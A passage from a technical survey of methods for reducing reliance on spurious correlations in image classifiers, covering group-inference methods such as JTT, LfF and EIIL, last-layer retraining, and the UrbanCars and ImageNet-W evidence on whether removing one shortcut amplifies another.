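whose gradient is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The first network therefore concentrates on examples that it already classifies well, which strengthens whatever bias it learned early.

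The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy, but gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D},$$

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss on that example and ℓ_D is the second network's. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1. A waterbird on land with losses of 2.7 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9.

When colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy on images with unrelated colours from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. LfF did less well on photographs, with a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

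### Splitting the data into environments

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel's *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), produces groups that another method can then use. An environment here is a part of the data in which a shortcut may behave differently from how it behaves elsewhere. The steps are:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
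2. Keep that model fixed and search for the division of the training examples into two environments that makes its outputs least consistent between them.
3. Train a new model with group DRO, or a similar method, using the environments as groups.

The search in step 2 looks for the largest violation of the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2],$$

where Φ(x) is the model's output for input x, and e₁ and e₂ are the environments. The condition requires any given output h to go with the same average label in both.

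Suppose the reference model looks only at the background in the 1,000 bird photographs and outputs "water" for 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds. We can put the 475 waterbirds in one environment and the 25 landbirds in another, then divide the "land" photographs so that landbirds go in the first environment and waterbirds in the second. Bird and background then agree in the first environment and conflict in the second, although nobody has labelled a background.

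Creager and colleagues prove that this division violates the condition as much as possible when the reference model uses only the spurious feature. But putting all the waterbirds in one environment and all the landbirds in the other would violate the condition just as much, and would reveal nothing about the background.

On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. On the CivilComments dataset of toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% with the true group labels.

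### What the early mistakes have to show

JTT, LfF and EIIL all rely on a network learning the shortcut before the core feature, so that most of its early mistakes are on conflicting examples. This holds fairly well on Waterbirds, where Creager and colleagues found that EIIL worked better with a reference model that had not finished training. JTT's worst-group accuracy there fell when the first model trained for far fewer than 40 passes or far more than 60.

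Creager and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumption fails. In their coloured digits, colour matched the label 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. They varied how well the digit's shape predicted the label by flipping some labels at random. With 25% flipped, colour was the better predictor and ERM relied on it. EIIL scored 68.4% on the test set and ERM 13.8%, out of a best possible 75%. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor. ERM learned shape and did well, but EIIL failed because the reference model's mistakes no longer pointed to colour.

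Early mistakes can have other causes. Nam and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, so a mislabelled example can look like one that conflicts with the shortcut. In the staircase experiments of Qiu, Kuang and Goel, networks learned the cue and the core feature together. If a dataset has two shortcuts, early mistakes may mostly reveal the one the network learned first.

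### Refitting only the last layer

The guessing methods retrain the whole network, as if its features were at fault. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

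| Training images | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds classified the birds about as well as the others once the background was removed. It had learned features for recognising the bird, but its predictions relied too heavily on the background.

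These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which could have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from random parameters on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder object. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. The researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to the networks' internal features, using data in which the two parts were unrelated. The new classifier identified the harder object with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing. It was less accurate on photographs of cars and trucks, unless the networks' original training data had included some mismatched images. Shah and colleagues' networks may therefore have learned more about the complex feature than their predictions showed.

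This led Kirichenko and colleagues to Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), a form of last-layer retraining:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its final layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Take a small set of other examples with equal numbers from each group, and fit a new linear classifier to the network's features for them.

The researchers drew ten random balanced subsets from the validation set, fitted the classifier to each, and averaged the weights. During fitting, a penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Its strength is the only setting to tune.

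On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. DFR matches group DRO's results with a fraction of the compute because it refits only one linear layer.

Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from the extra data. The validation set has about 1,200 images, and half of its waterbirds are on land, so it should contain well over 100 such examples, compared with 56 in the training set. The examples also need to be new to the network, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on the original training data worked considerably worse.

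A new last layer can use only the features that reach it. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, training only the final layer on clean data left about a third of the error that the shortcut had added. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

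DFR is also less effective against a bias that is present throughout a network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

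### Where group labels come back

DFR uses group labels to fit its last layer. JTT and LfF train without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose the settings for both by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared methods by how much group-label information they use, and adds LfF from Liu and colleagues. The results date from 2020 to 2022.

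| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| LfF | None | Validation set | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | None | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| CnC | None | Validation set | 88.5% | 88.8% | – | 68.9% |
| SSA | Validation set | Validation set | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
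| DFR | Validation set | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | Training set | Validation set | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The survey by Ye and colleagues describes the remaining two methods. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) uses an ERM model to find examples of the same class with different spurious features, then trains a second model to represent them similarly. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) trains a model to predict the spurious feature from a few examples labelled with it, then uses the model's predictions to label the rest.

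Without group labels for tuning, most of the benefit disappears. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments but chose the settings by average validation accuracy:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
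| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When Liu and colleagues tuned an ERM model on worst-group accuracy, it scored 72.6% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 47.2% in CelebA. Every method tuned on average accuracy did worse. Tuning on average accuracy favours weaker penalties and longer training, which let the second model memorise the upweighted examples.

Tuning may need only a few labels, though somebody still has to know what the groups are. JTT reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

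In the wider search by Idrissi and colleagues, ERM tuned with group labels came within two points of JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA. JTT led by five points on MultiNLI and eight on CivilComments. The comparison is rough because the two teams searched different settings, but it suggests that much of JTT's gain on the image datasets came from the validation labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should use them to fit the model, not just to tune it.

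Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022) set out in *AGRO* to remove the need for validation labels as well. They train a second network, the grouper, to assign each example a probability of belonging to each group. The grouper chooses groups that make the worst group's loss as high as possible, and the classifier then trains to reduce that loss. Because a network that fits all its training data can hide its likely mistakes, they split the data into parts and, for each part, record the errors of a model trained on the others. They report worst-group performance 8% higher on average than earlier group-discovery methods.

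When people examined AGRO's groups for CelebA, they found that hats, sunglasses and short hair were also correlated with the label "not blond". The benchmark's group labels don't include these features.

### One dataset, two explanations

Better guessing cannot solve the problem completely. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone don't determine which features keep a stable relation to the label across environments.

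Their example has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each of which is either 0 or 1. The data come in equal parts from two environments, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. There are two possible histories:

| | X₁ matches Y | X₂ matches Y |
|---|---|---|
| History A, first environment | 75% | 80% |
| History A, second environment | 75% | 90% |
| History B, first environment | 80% | 85% |
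| History B, second environment | 70% | 85% |

In history A, X₁ is the stable feature and causes the label. In history B, X₂ does. After mixing, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ 85% of the time in both histories. The combinations are equally common too:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{both match}) &= 0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375\\
P(\text{only } X_1 \text{ matches}) &= 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125\\
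P(\text{only } X_2 \text{ matches}) &= 0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125\\
P(\text{neither matches}) &= 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375
\end{aligned}$$

More data from the same mixture would not help, because the two histories give identical distributions. An algorithm that is given only inputs and labels must treat them alike, so it will rely on an unstable feature in at least one of them. By the general theorem, whenever spurious features correlate with the label, some other process could have produced the same data with at least one of those features stable.

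Lin and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. Shape was the stable feature and colour the unstable one in one dataset, and the roles were reversed in the other. ERM had almost the same training accuracy on both, 86.4% and 86.3%. In testing, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Test accuracy | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
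| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. It did well on both datasets because it was given the environment each example came from. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) did well only where its assumption held.

Environment labels show which feature is the shortcut, because anyone can count how often each feature matches the label in each environment and see which rate changes. ZIN, Lin and colleagues' method, instead uses an extra variable that often comes with the data, such as the date of a record or the location of a satellite image. It learns to divide the examples into environments based on this variable, choosing the division in which separate classifiers improve most on a shared one. The variable has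 to be related to the change in how often the shortcut matches the label. For the bird photographs, dates would help only if the match between bird and background varied with the season.

A validation set with group labels breaks the tie too, because it names the feature that should not matter. Another option is a second dataset with a different mix of groups, which Han and Zou (2024) use in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the spurious feature by maximising

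$$I(y;\hat a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat a)\big),$$

where â is the predicted spurious feature and γ sets the balance between the terms. The first term measures how much â reveals about the label in training. The second measures how much that relation changes in the comparison data, so a feature with a stable relation gains nothing from it.

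Han and Zou describe GIC as needing no additional information, but a comparison set with a different group mix is additional information in Lin and colleagues' sense. Han and Zou also allow the comparison set to be an uneven resample of the training data. Resampling adds no new evidence about which feature is stable, so the choice of feature must then come from how the researcher resamples.

Researchers are still developing methods that don't need group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) notes that existing methods typically rely on group annotations, and proposes using a model's uncertainty to detect spurious correlations instead. If that uncertainty comes only from the training inputs and labels, Lin and colleagues' theorem applies to this method too, and the method has to assume that uncertainty and shortcuts are correlated. *Discovering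 Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) and *ProME* (2026) continue the work on inferring groups, and *ProME* also addresses model selection.

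## Does mitigating one shortcut increase reliance on another?

Waterbirds cannot show whether mitigating one shortcut increases reliance on another, because its test set breaks only one known correlation. The first signs of a trade-off came from work on image noise, and researchers later built datasets with two or more known cues to test for it directly.

### An early sign from image noise

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) studies two ways of making networks withstand small disturbances in images. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images, and adversarial training alters them to confuse the network as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, both methods made networks more accurate on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast.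 Ford and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

Yin and colleagues explained this by frequency. Low frequencies in an image are its broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies are its fine detail. Random noise has much more of its energy in the fine detail than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the broad areas. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and depends more on the broad areas, so its accuracy falls more when those change. When the researchers added noise only at the lowest frequencies, an ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the two noise-trained networks, but the noise-trained networks did far better when the noise was at high frequencies.

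This resembles a trade between shortcuts because fine detail and blobs of colour can each predict the label. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs reduced to their fine detail were right more than half the time, even though people can hardly see what is left. With only blobs of colour, networks were still right over 30% of the time.

Frequency did not explain everything, because when Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The trade-off was also avoidable, since AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image alterations, improved accuracy on nearly every kind of image damage. These experiments could not show one spurious cue replacing another, because nobody controlled how well each frequency band predicted the label.

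### UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compared removing shortcuts to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Their UrbanCars dataset tests whether a classifier can tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as pickups and vans). Each image has a car in the middle, with a smaller object on the right and a scene behind them. The scene is either urban (such as an alley or petrol station) or country (a forest, field or desert road). The object is either urban (such as a fire hydrant or traffic light) or country (a cow, horse or sheep).

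In training, the background and the object each agree with the car's label 95% of the time, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025) lists the resulting number of training images for each of the two labels:

| | Object agrees | Object misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees | 3,610 | 190 |
| Background misleads | 190 | 10 |

In UrbanCars, the two labels and two cues combine to make eight groups, and both cues conflict with the label in only 20 of the 8,000 training images. The labels are equally common, so UrbanCars lacks the class imbalance that acts as a second shortcut in Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds. The test set has 125 images from each group.

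Li and colleagues measure three shortcut gaps. Let A with a subscript be accuracy on one kind of test image, averaged over the two labels. Accuracy on the training mix is then

$$A_{\text{mix}} = 0.9025\,A_{\text{agree}} + 0.0475\,A_{\text{bg}} + 0.0475\,A_{\text{obj}} + 0.0025\,A_{\text{both}},$$

where the subscripts mean that both cues agree with the label, that only the background misleads, that only the object misleads, and that both mislead. The gaps are

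$$A_{\text{bg}} - A_{\text{mix}}, \qquad A_{\text{obj}} - A_{\text{mix}}, \qquad A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{mix}} .$$

In the images used to measure the background gap, the object still agrees with the label, so relying on the object helps a network classify them.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs, kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and averaged the results of six runs. With ERM, the model scored 97.6% on the training mix and about 99% on images where both cues agreed. Compared with the 97.6% score, accuracy fell by 15.3 points to about 82% when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points to about 86% when only the object was, and by 69.2 points to about 28% when both were, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The combined gap is much larger than the sum of the two single gaps because one reliable cue largely makes up for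 a misleading one.

### Labels for one cue but not the other

In their main test, Li and colleagues gave each method labels for only one of the two cues, including in the validation data. They tried group DRO, group subsampling, last-layer retraining and domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each value of the labelled cue on top of shared features. The table gives the gaps in points.

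| Labels | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | ERM | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| | Domain-independent | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| | Last-layer retraining | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object only | ERM | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
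| | Domain-independent | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| | Last-layer retraining | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

In all eight cases, the gap for the labelled cue narrowed and the gap for the unlabelled one widened. Choosing when to stop training to suit the labelled cue cannot explain this by itself, because ERM used the same validation labels and its gaps hardly changed.

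Subsampling with object labels caused the largest change, widening the background gap from −15.4 to −60.2. Balancing the object leaves 800 training images, in which the object no longer predicts the label but the background still matches it about 95% of the time. The trained network was right on 32.9% of test images when only the background conflicted with the label and 30.7% when the object did too. It had practically stopped using the object and relied mostly on the background.

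Last-layer retraining had the smallest effect on both the labelled and unlabelled shortcuts. It widened the unlabelled gaps by 2.3 and 3.7 points, or about six and nine of the 250 images that each gap depends on. Li and colleagues call it more conservative because it removes less of the labelled shortcut, but with less risk of amplifying the unlabelled one. However, they refitted the layer on the original training images, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found works considerably worse than using new ones.

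With labels for both cues, none of the four methods widened any of the gaps:

| Labels for both cues | Accuracy on training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (labels used only for stopping) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
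| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Accuracy on the training mix fell by 6 to 27 points. Subsampling lost the most because it can keep only ten images from each of the eight groups, or 80 out of 8,000. Its gaps are small mainly because its accuracy is low everywhere. When both cues misled, it was right 64.8% of the time, compared with 75.2% for group DRO.

### Methods without shortcut labels

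Li and colleagues also tested methods that train without shortcut labels, using labels for both cues only to decide when to stop. These are some of the results:

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| CF+F | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| LfF | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
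| JTT, first model trained for one pass | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, first model trained for one pass | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

JTT and EIIL both infer groups from the output of a briefly trained first model, and the length of that training determined which shortcut they mitigated. After one pass, both methods narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap. After two passes, they did the reverse. Li and colleagues relate this to what the first model had learned. After one pass, its predictions on balanced validation images matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. That accounts for the one-pass results but doesn't explain why the two-pass versions mitigated mainly the object shortcut when the first model used both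 cues about equally.

Training JTT's first model for 40 to 60 passes, as Liu and colleagues did on Waterbirds, produced almost the same gaps as ERM. Li and colleagues also tried a version of LfF with two deliberately biased networks, hoping each would find a different shortcut. All three of its gaps were slightly worse than ERM's.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. It tripled the background gap and also widened the gap when both cues are misleading. Li and colleagues suggest that labelling by area favours whatever fills most of the picture, which is usually the background. CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 73.9% to 47.4%. Waterbirds has no object cue for CutMix to suppress, so CutMix seems to have increased reliance on the background directly there, rather than replacing one shortcut with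 another.

Some of the increases that Li and colleagues count as amplification are very small. CF+F replaces the background with random noise in some training images and greys out the car in others. It nearly eliminated the object gap and narrowed the combined gap from −69.2 to −19.4, but they list it as amplifying the background shortcut because the background gap widened by 0.7 points, or fewer than two images out of 250. Spectral decoupling narrowed the object gap by almost 8 points without widening the background or combined gap, so mitigating one shortcut does not always amplify another, even on this dataset.

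### The carton watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in ImageNet. Many training photographs in its "carton" class (cardboard boxes) have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have one, and a ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all 1,000 classes.

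To test for this shortcut, the researchers laid a translucent line of Chinese characters over every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across a range of models, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7.

The carton shortcut probably accounts for only part of the 26.7-point fall. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so most of the new errors must have been predictions of other classes. The fall also depended on the wording, and Li and colleagues chose the wording with the largest effect. Six Chinese numerals lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points, and a row of English letters by 5.5. The rise in accuracy on cartons measures the shortcut more specifically, and it was still 22 points with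 the numerals.

ImageNet-W gives a third known cue in ImageNet, alongside texture and background. The texture gap is the fall in accuracy when a program repaints the images in the style of artworks. The background gap is the fall when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class. Li and colleagues designed an augmentation against the watermark and took existing ones against texture and background. They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with each:

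| Augmentation | Watermark gap | Rise on cartons | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Random watermarks | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Repainted textures | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Swapped backgrounds | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |

Each augmentation reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted but made at least one other measure worse. A plausible explanation for the carton results is that repainting an image often leaves the characters legible or makes them stand out more, while swapping the background leaves them in place because they lie over the object.

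The increases are small, however. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a change of two points on cartons is one image, and the rise from +30 to +36 is three images. Random watermarks widened the background gap by 0.15 points. Across all twelve methods, Li and colleagues mark 28 results as amplification. In 19 of these, the measure grew by 1% to 9% relative to ERM. Six of the other nine are carton results that depend on two to four images each. Two of the remaining three belong to EIIL, which also lost almost 5 points of ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so many of these differences could be noise.

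Retraining only the last layer may have kept the effects small. In a ResNet-50 trained entirely on repainted images, the texture gap almost vanished, shrinking from −69.0 to −4.3, while the rise on cartons grew from 40 to 52 points (a difference of six images) and the background gap widened from −5.5 to −7.8. This is better evidence of a trade-off, but the network's ordinary accuracy was only 60%, and watermarks lowered its overall accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.6 for ERM.

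### Pretrained models

Li and colleagues also compared ERM with models from around 2021 and 2022 that were trained on much larger datasets or without labels. Watermarks lowered the accuracy of SEER, trained on a billion images, by 6.5 points, compared with 14.2 for an ERM model of the same design, but SEER's background gap was larger, at −7.1 versus −6.4. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, was far better than ERM at recognising drawings and other unusual depictions. But when the researchers fitted only a new last layer to SWAG's features, its background gap was −10.4, nearly twice ERM's −5.4.

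These comparisons are weaker evidence than the UrbanCars experiments, because nobody took a model and removed one of its shortcuts. The models differ from ERM in their data and training methods, either of which could affect any of the gaps. The gaps also depended on how a model was adapted to ImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole SWAG network gave a background gap of −4.4, which is better than ERM's.

A gap can also widen because a model improves. With the ViT-L architecture, a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had a texture gap of −62.5, compared with −61.4 for ERM. Li and colleagues mark this as amplification. But the masked autoencoder classified 23.5% of the repainted images correctly, compared with 18.2% for ERM, so it did better on the images meant to reveal the shortcut. Its gap was wider because its accuracy on ordinary images rose even more, by 6.3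 points.

### When both cues mislead

The UrbanCars experiments with labels for one cue are much stronger evidence of amplification. Most of their effects are large, and all eight are in the same direction. But the combined gap also narrowed in all eight. Converting the gaps into accuracy shows where each method gained and lost. The last column averages accuracy over the four combinations of cues, which are equally common in the test set.

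| Labels | Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead | Average over combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | ERM | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% | 74.6% |
| | Group DRO | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| | Domain-independent | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| | Subsampling | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| | Last-layer retraining | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% | 77.2% |
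| Object only | ERM | 82.2% | 86.6% | 28.8% | 74.2% |
| | Group DRO | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 74.5% |
| | Domain-independent | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| | Subsampling | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% | 63.9% |
| | Last-layer retraining | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% | 74.7% |

With background labels, group DRO left the average unchanged. It gained 8.6 points when only the background was misleading and 10.2 when both cues were, but lost 17.4 when only the object was. Domain-independent training gained more than it lost. Subsampling with object labels lost 10 points on average. It gained 1.9 points when both cues were misleading, but that is only about five images.

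The accuracies also show why a wider gap does not prove greater reliance on a shortcut. When only the background is misleading, the object can still help the network classify the image correctly. If a method trains the network to ignore the object, the network loses that help and the background gap widens, even if the network relies on the background no more than before.

### A rerun and some related experiments

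In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) reran several of these methods on a rebuilt copy of UrbanCars. JTT and EIIL again used a first model trained for one epoch.

| | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Li and colleagues: EIIL | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| Li and colleagues: JTT | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Alavi: ERM | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
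| Alavi: EIIL | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 |
| Alavi: JTT | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 |

EIIL showed no amplification in the rerun, but it narrowed the background gap by only 1.1 points, compared with 11.1 in the original experiment, so the object gap had little opportunity to widen. The result casts doubt on how reliably EIIL works, but provides little evidence about whether it amplifies other shortcuts when it does work.

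The two protocols differ in several ways that could explain this. Li and colleagues trained for 300 passes, used group-labelled validation data to decide when to stop, and averaged six runs. Alavi trained for 100 passes with a different learning-rate schedule, kept the last version of the ERM and EIIL networks, and averaged three runs. The stopping rule is a likely cause. EIIL passes its inferred groups to group DRO, and Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO had little advantage over ERM in most of their tests when networks trained until they fit every training example.

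JTT widened the object gap in Alavi's rerun from −10.1 to −16.4, with a standard deviation of 4.7 over the three runs. Sebra, another method that trains without group labels, widened it to −14.8, but with a standard deviation of 8.0. JTT's background gap shrank by 7.1 points, but 6.3 points of that came from lower accuracy on the training mix. Accuracy when only the background was misleading rose just from 90.2% to 91.0%. It fell from 88.4% to 75.8% when only the object was misleading, and rose from 37.1% to 75.7% when both were.

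Alavi found clearer evidence with a version of Waterbirds that has two cues. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark goes with one type of bird in 90%. Alavi built the images from separate layers, so he could randomise one cue in every training image without changing anything else. The table gives accuracy over five runs of a pretrained ResNet-50.

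| Cue randomised in training | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Randomising the watermark lowered the network's accuracy by 3.8 points when the background was misleading, and randomising the background lowered it by 5.7 points when the watermark was misleading. The uncertainty on both figures is under half a point. These are changes in accuracy, not in gaps, so a fall in performance on the training mix cannot produce them. They are far smaller than most of the changes on UrbanCars.

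The loss was much larger with more cues. Alavi added eight artificial cues, including a coloured patch and a border, to photographs of cats and dogs, and randomised four of them in training. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four cues were misleading. The paper also proposes a theory that predicts such losses and a method to prevent them. It has a single author, who discloses that AI tools helped with the proofs, the code and running the experiments, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

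In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the question by adding cues instead of removing them. They trained models on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and tested them on images with random backgrounds and watermarks. Models trained with the background cue did worst, those trained with only the watermark cue did fairly well, and those trained with both fell in between. This suggests that adding the watermark reduced reliance on the background. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut could push a model back towards a strong one. They did not test this by removing a cue from a model, so the result is related evidence and not a replication.

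### Gap or worst-group accuracy?

Whether a method appears to amplify a shortcut depends on the measure. Li and colleagues introduced their gaps because worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars mostly reflects the images where both cues mislead. A method can raise that score while doing much worse on images where only one cue misleads.

Later papers still often use worst-group accuracy. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists 28.4% for ERM, 34.0% for LfF, 50.6% for EIIL, 55.8% for JTT and 75.2% for group DRO with labels for both cues. LfF, EIIL and JTT all improve on ERM by this measure, although each widened the object gap. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) repeats the Whac-A-Mole claim but reports only worst-group and average accuracy, so its UrbanCars results cannot show whether its method avoids the problem.

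These five scores don't appear to be true worst-group accuracies either. Each equals Li and colleagues' accuracy on the training mix plus their combined gap, which is negative (for ERM, 97.6 + (−69.2) = 28.4). This sum is the average accuracy over the two groups in which both cues mislead, and accuracy on the worse of the two can be much lower. In Alavi's rerun, ERM averaged 37.1% on those groups but only 20.0% on the worst one. A new method evaluated by its true worst-group accuracy is therefore at a disadvantage when compared with these older figures.

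Gaps have the opposite weakness, as JTT's background gap in the rerun shows. A gap can shrink because the model gets worse on ordinary images, or widen because it gets better on them. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every combination of misleading cues, which avoids both problems and requires only four numbers for UrbanCars.

Which of those numbers matters most depends on how the data will change. Suppose a network trained on UrbanCars has to classify farm trucks in town with livestock beside them. Only the background is misleading, and subsampling with object labels would cut accuracy on such images from 82.2% to 32.9%. If the trucks are next to fire hydrants instead, both the background and the object are misleading, and the same subsampling would raise accuracy from 28.8% to 30.7%.

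## Why does the second shortcut get worse?

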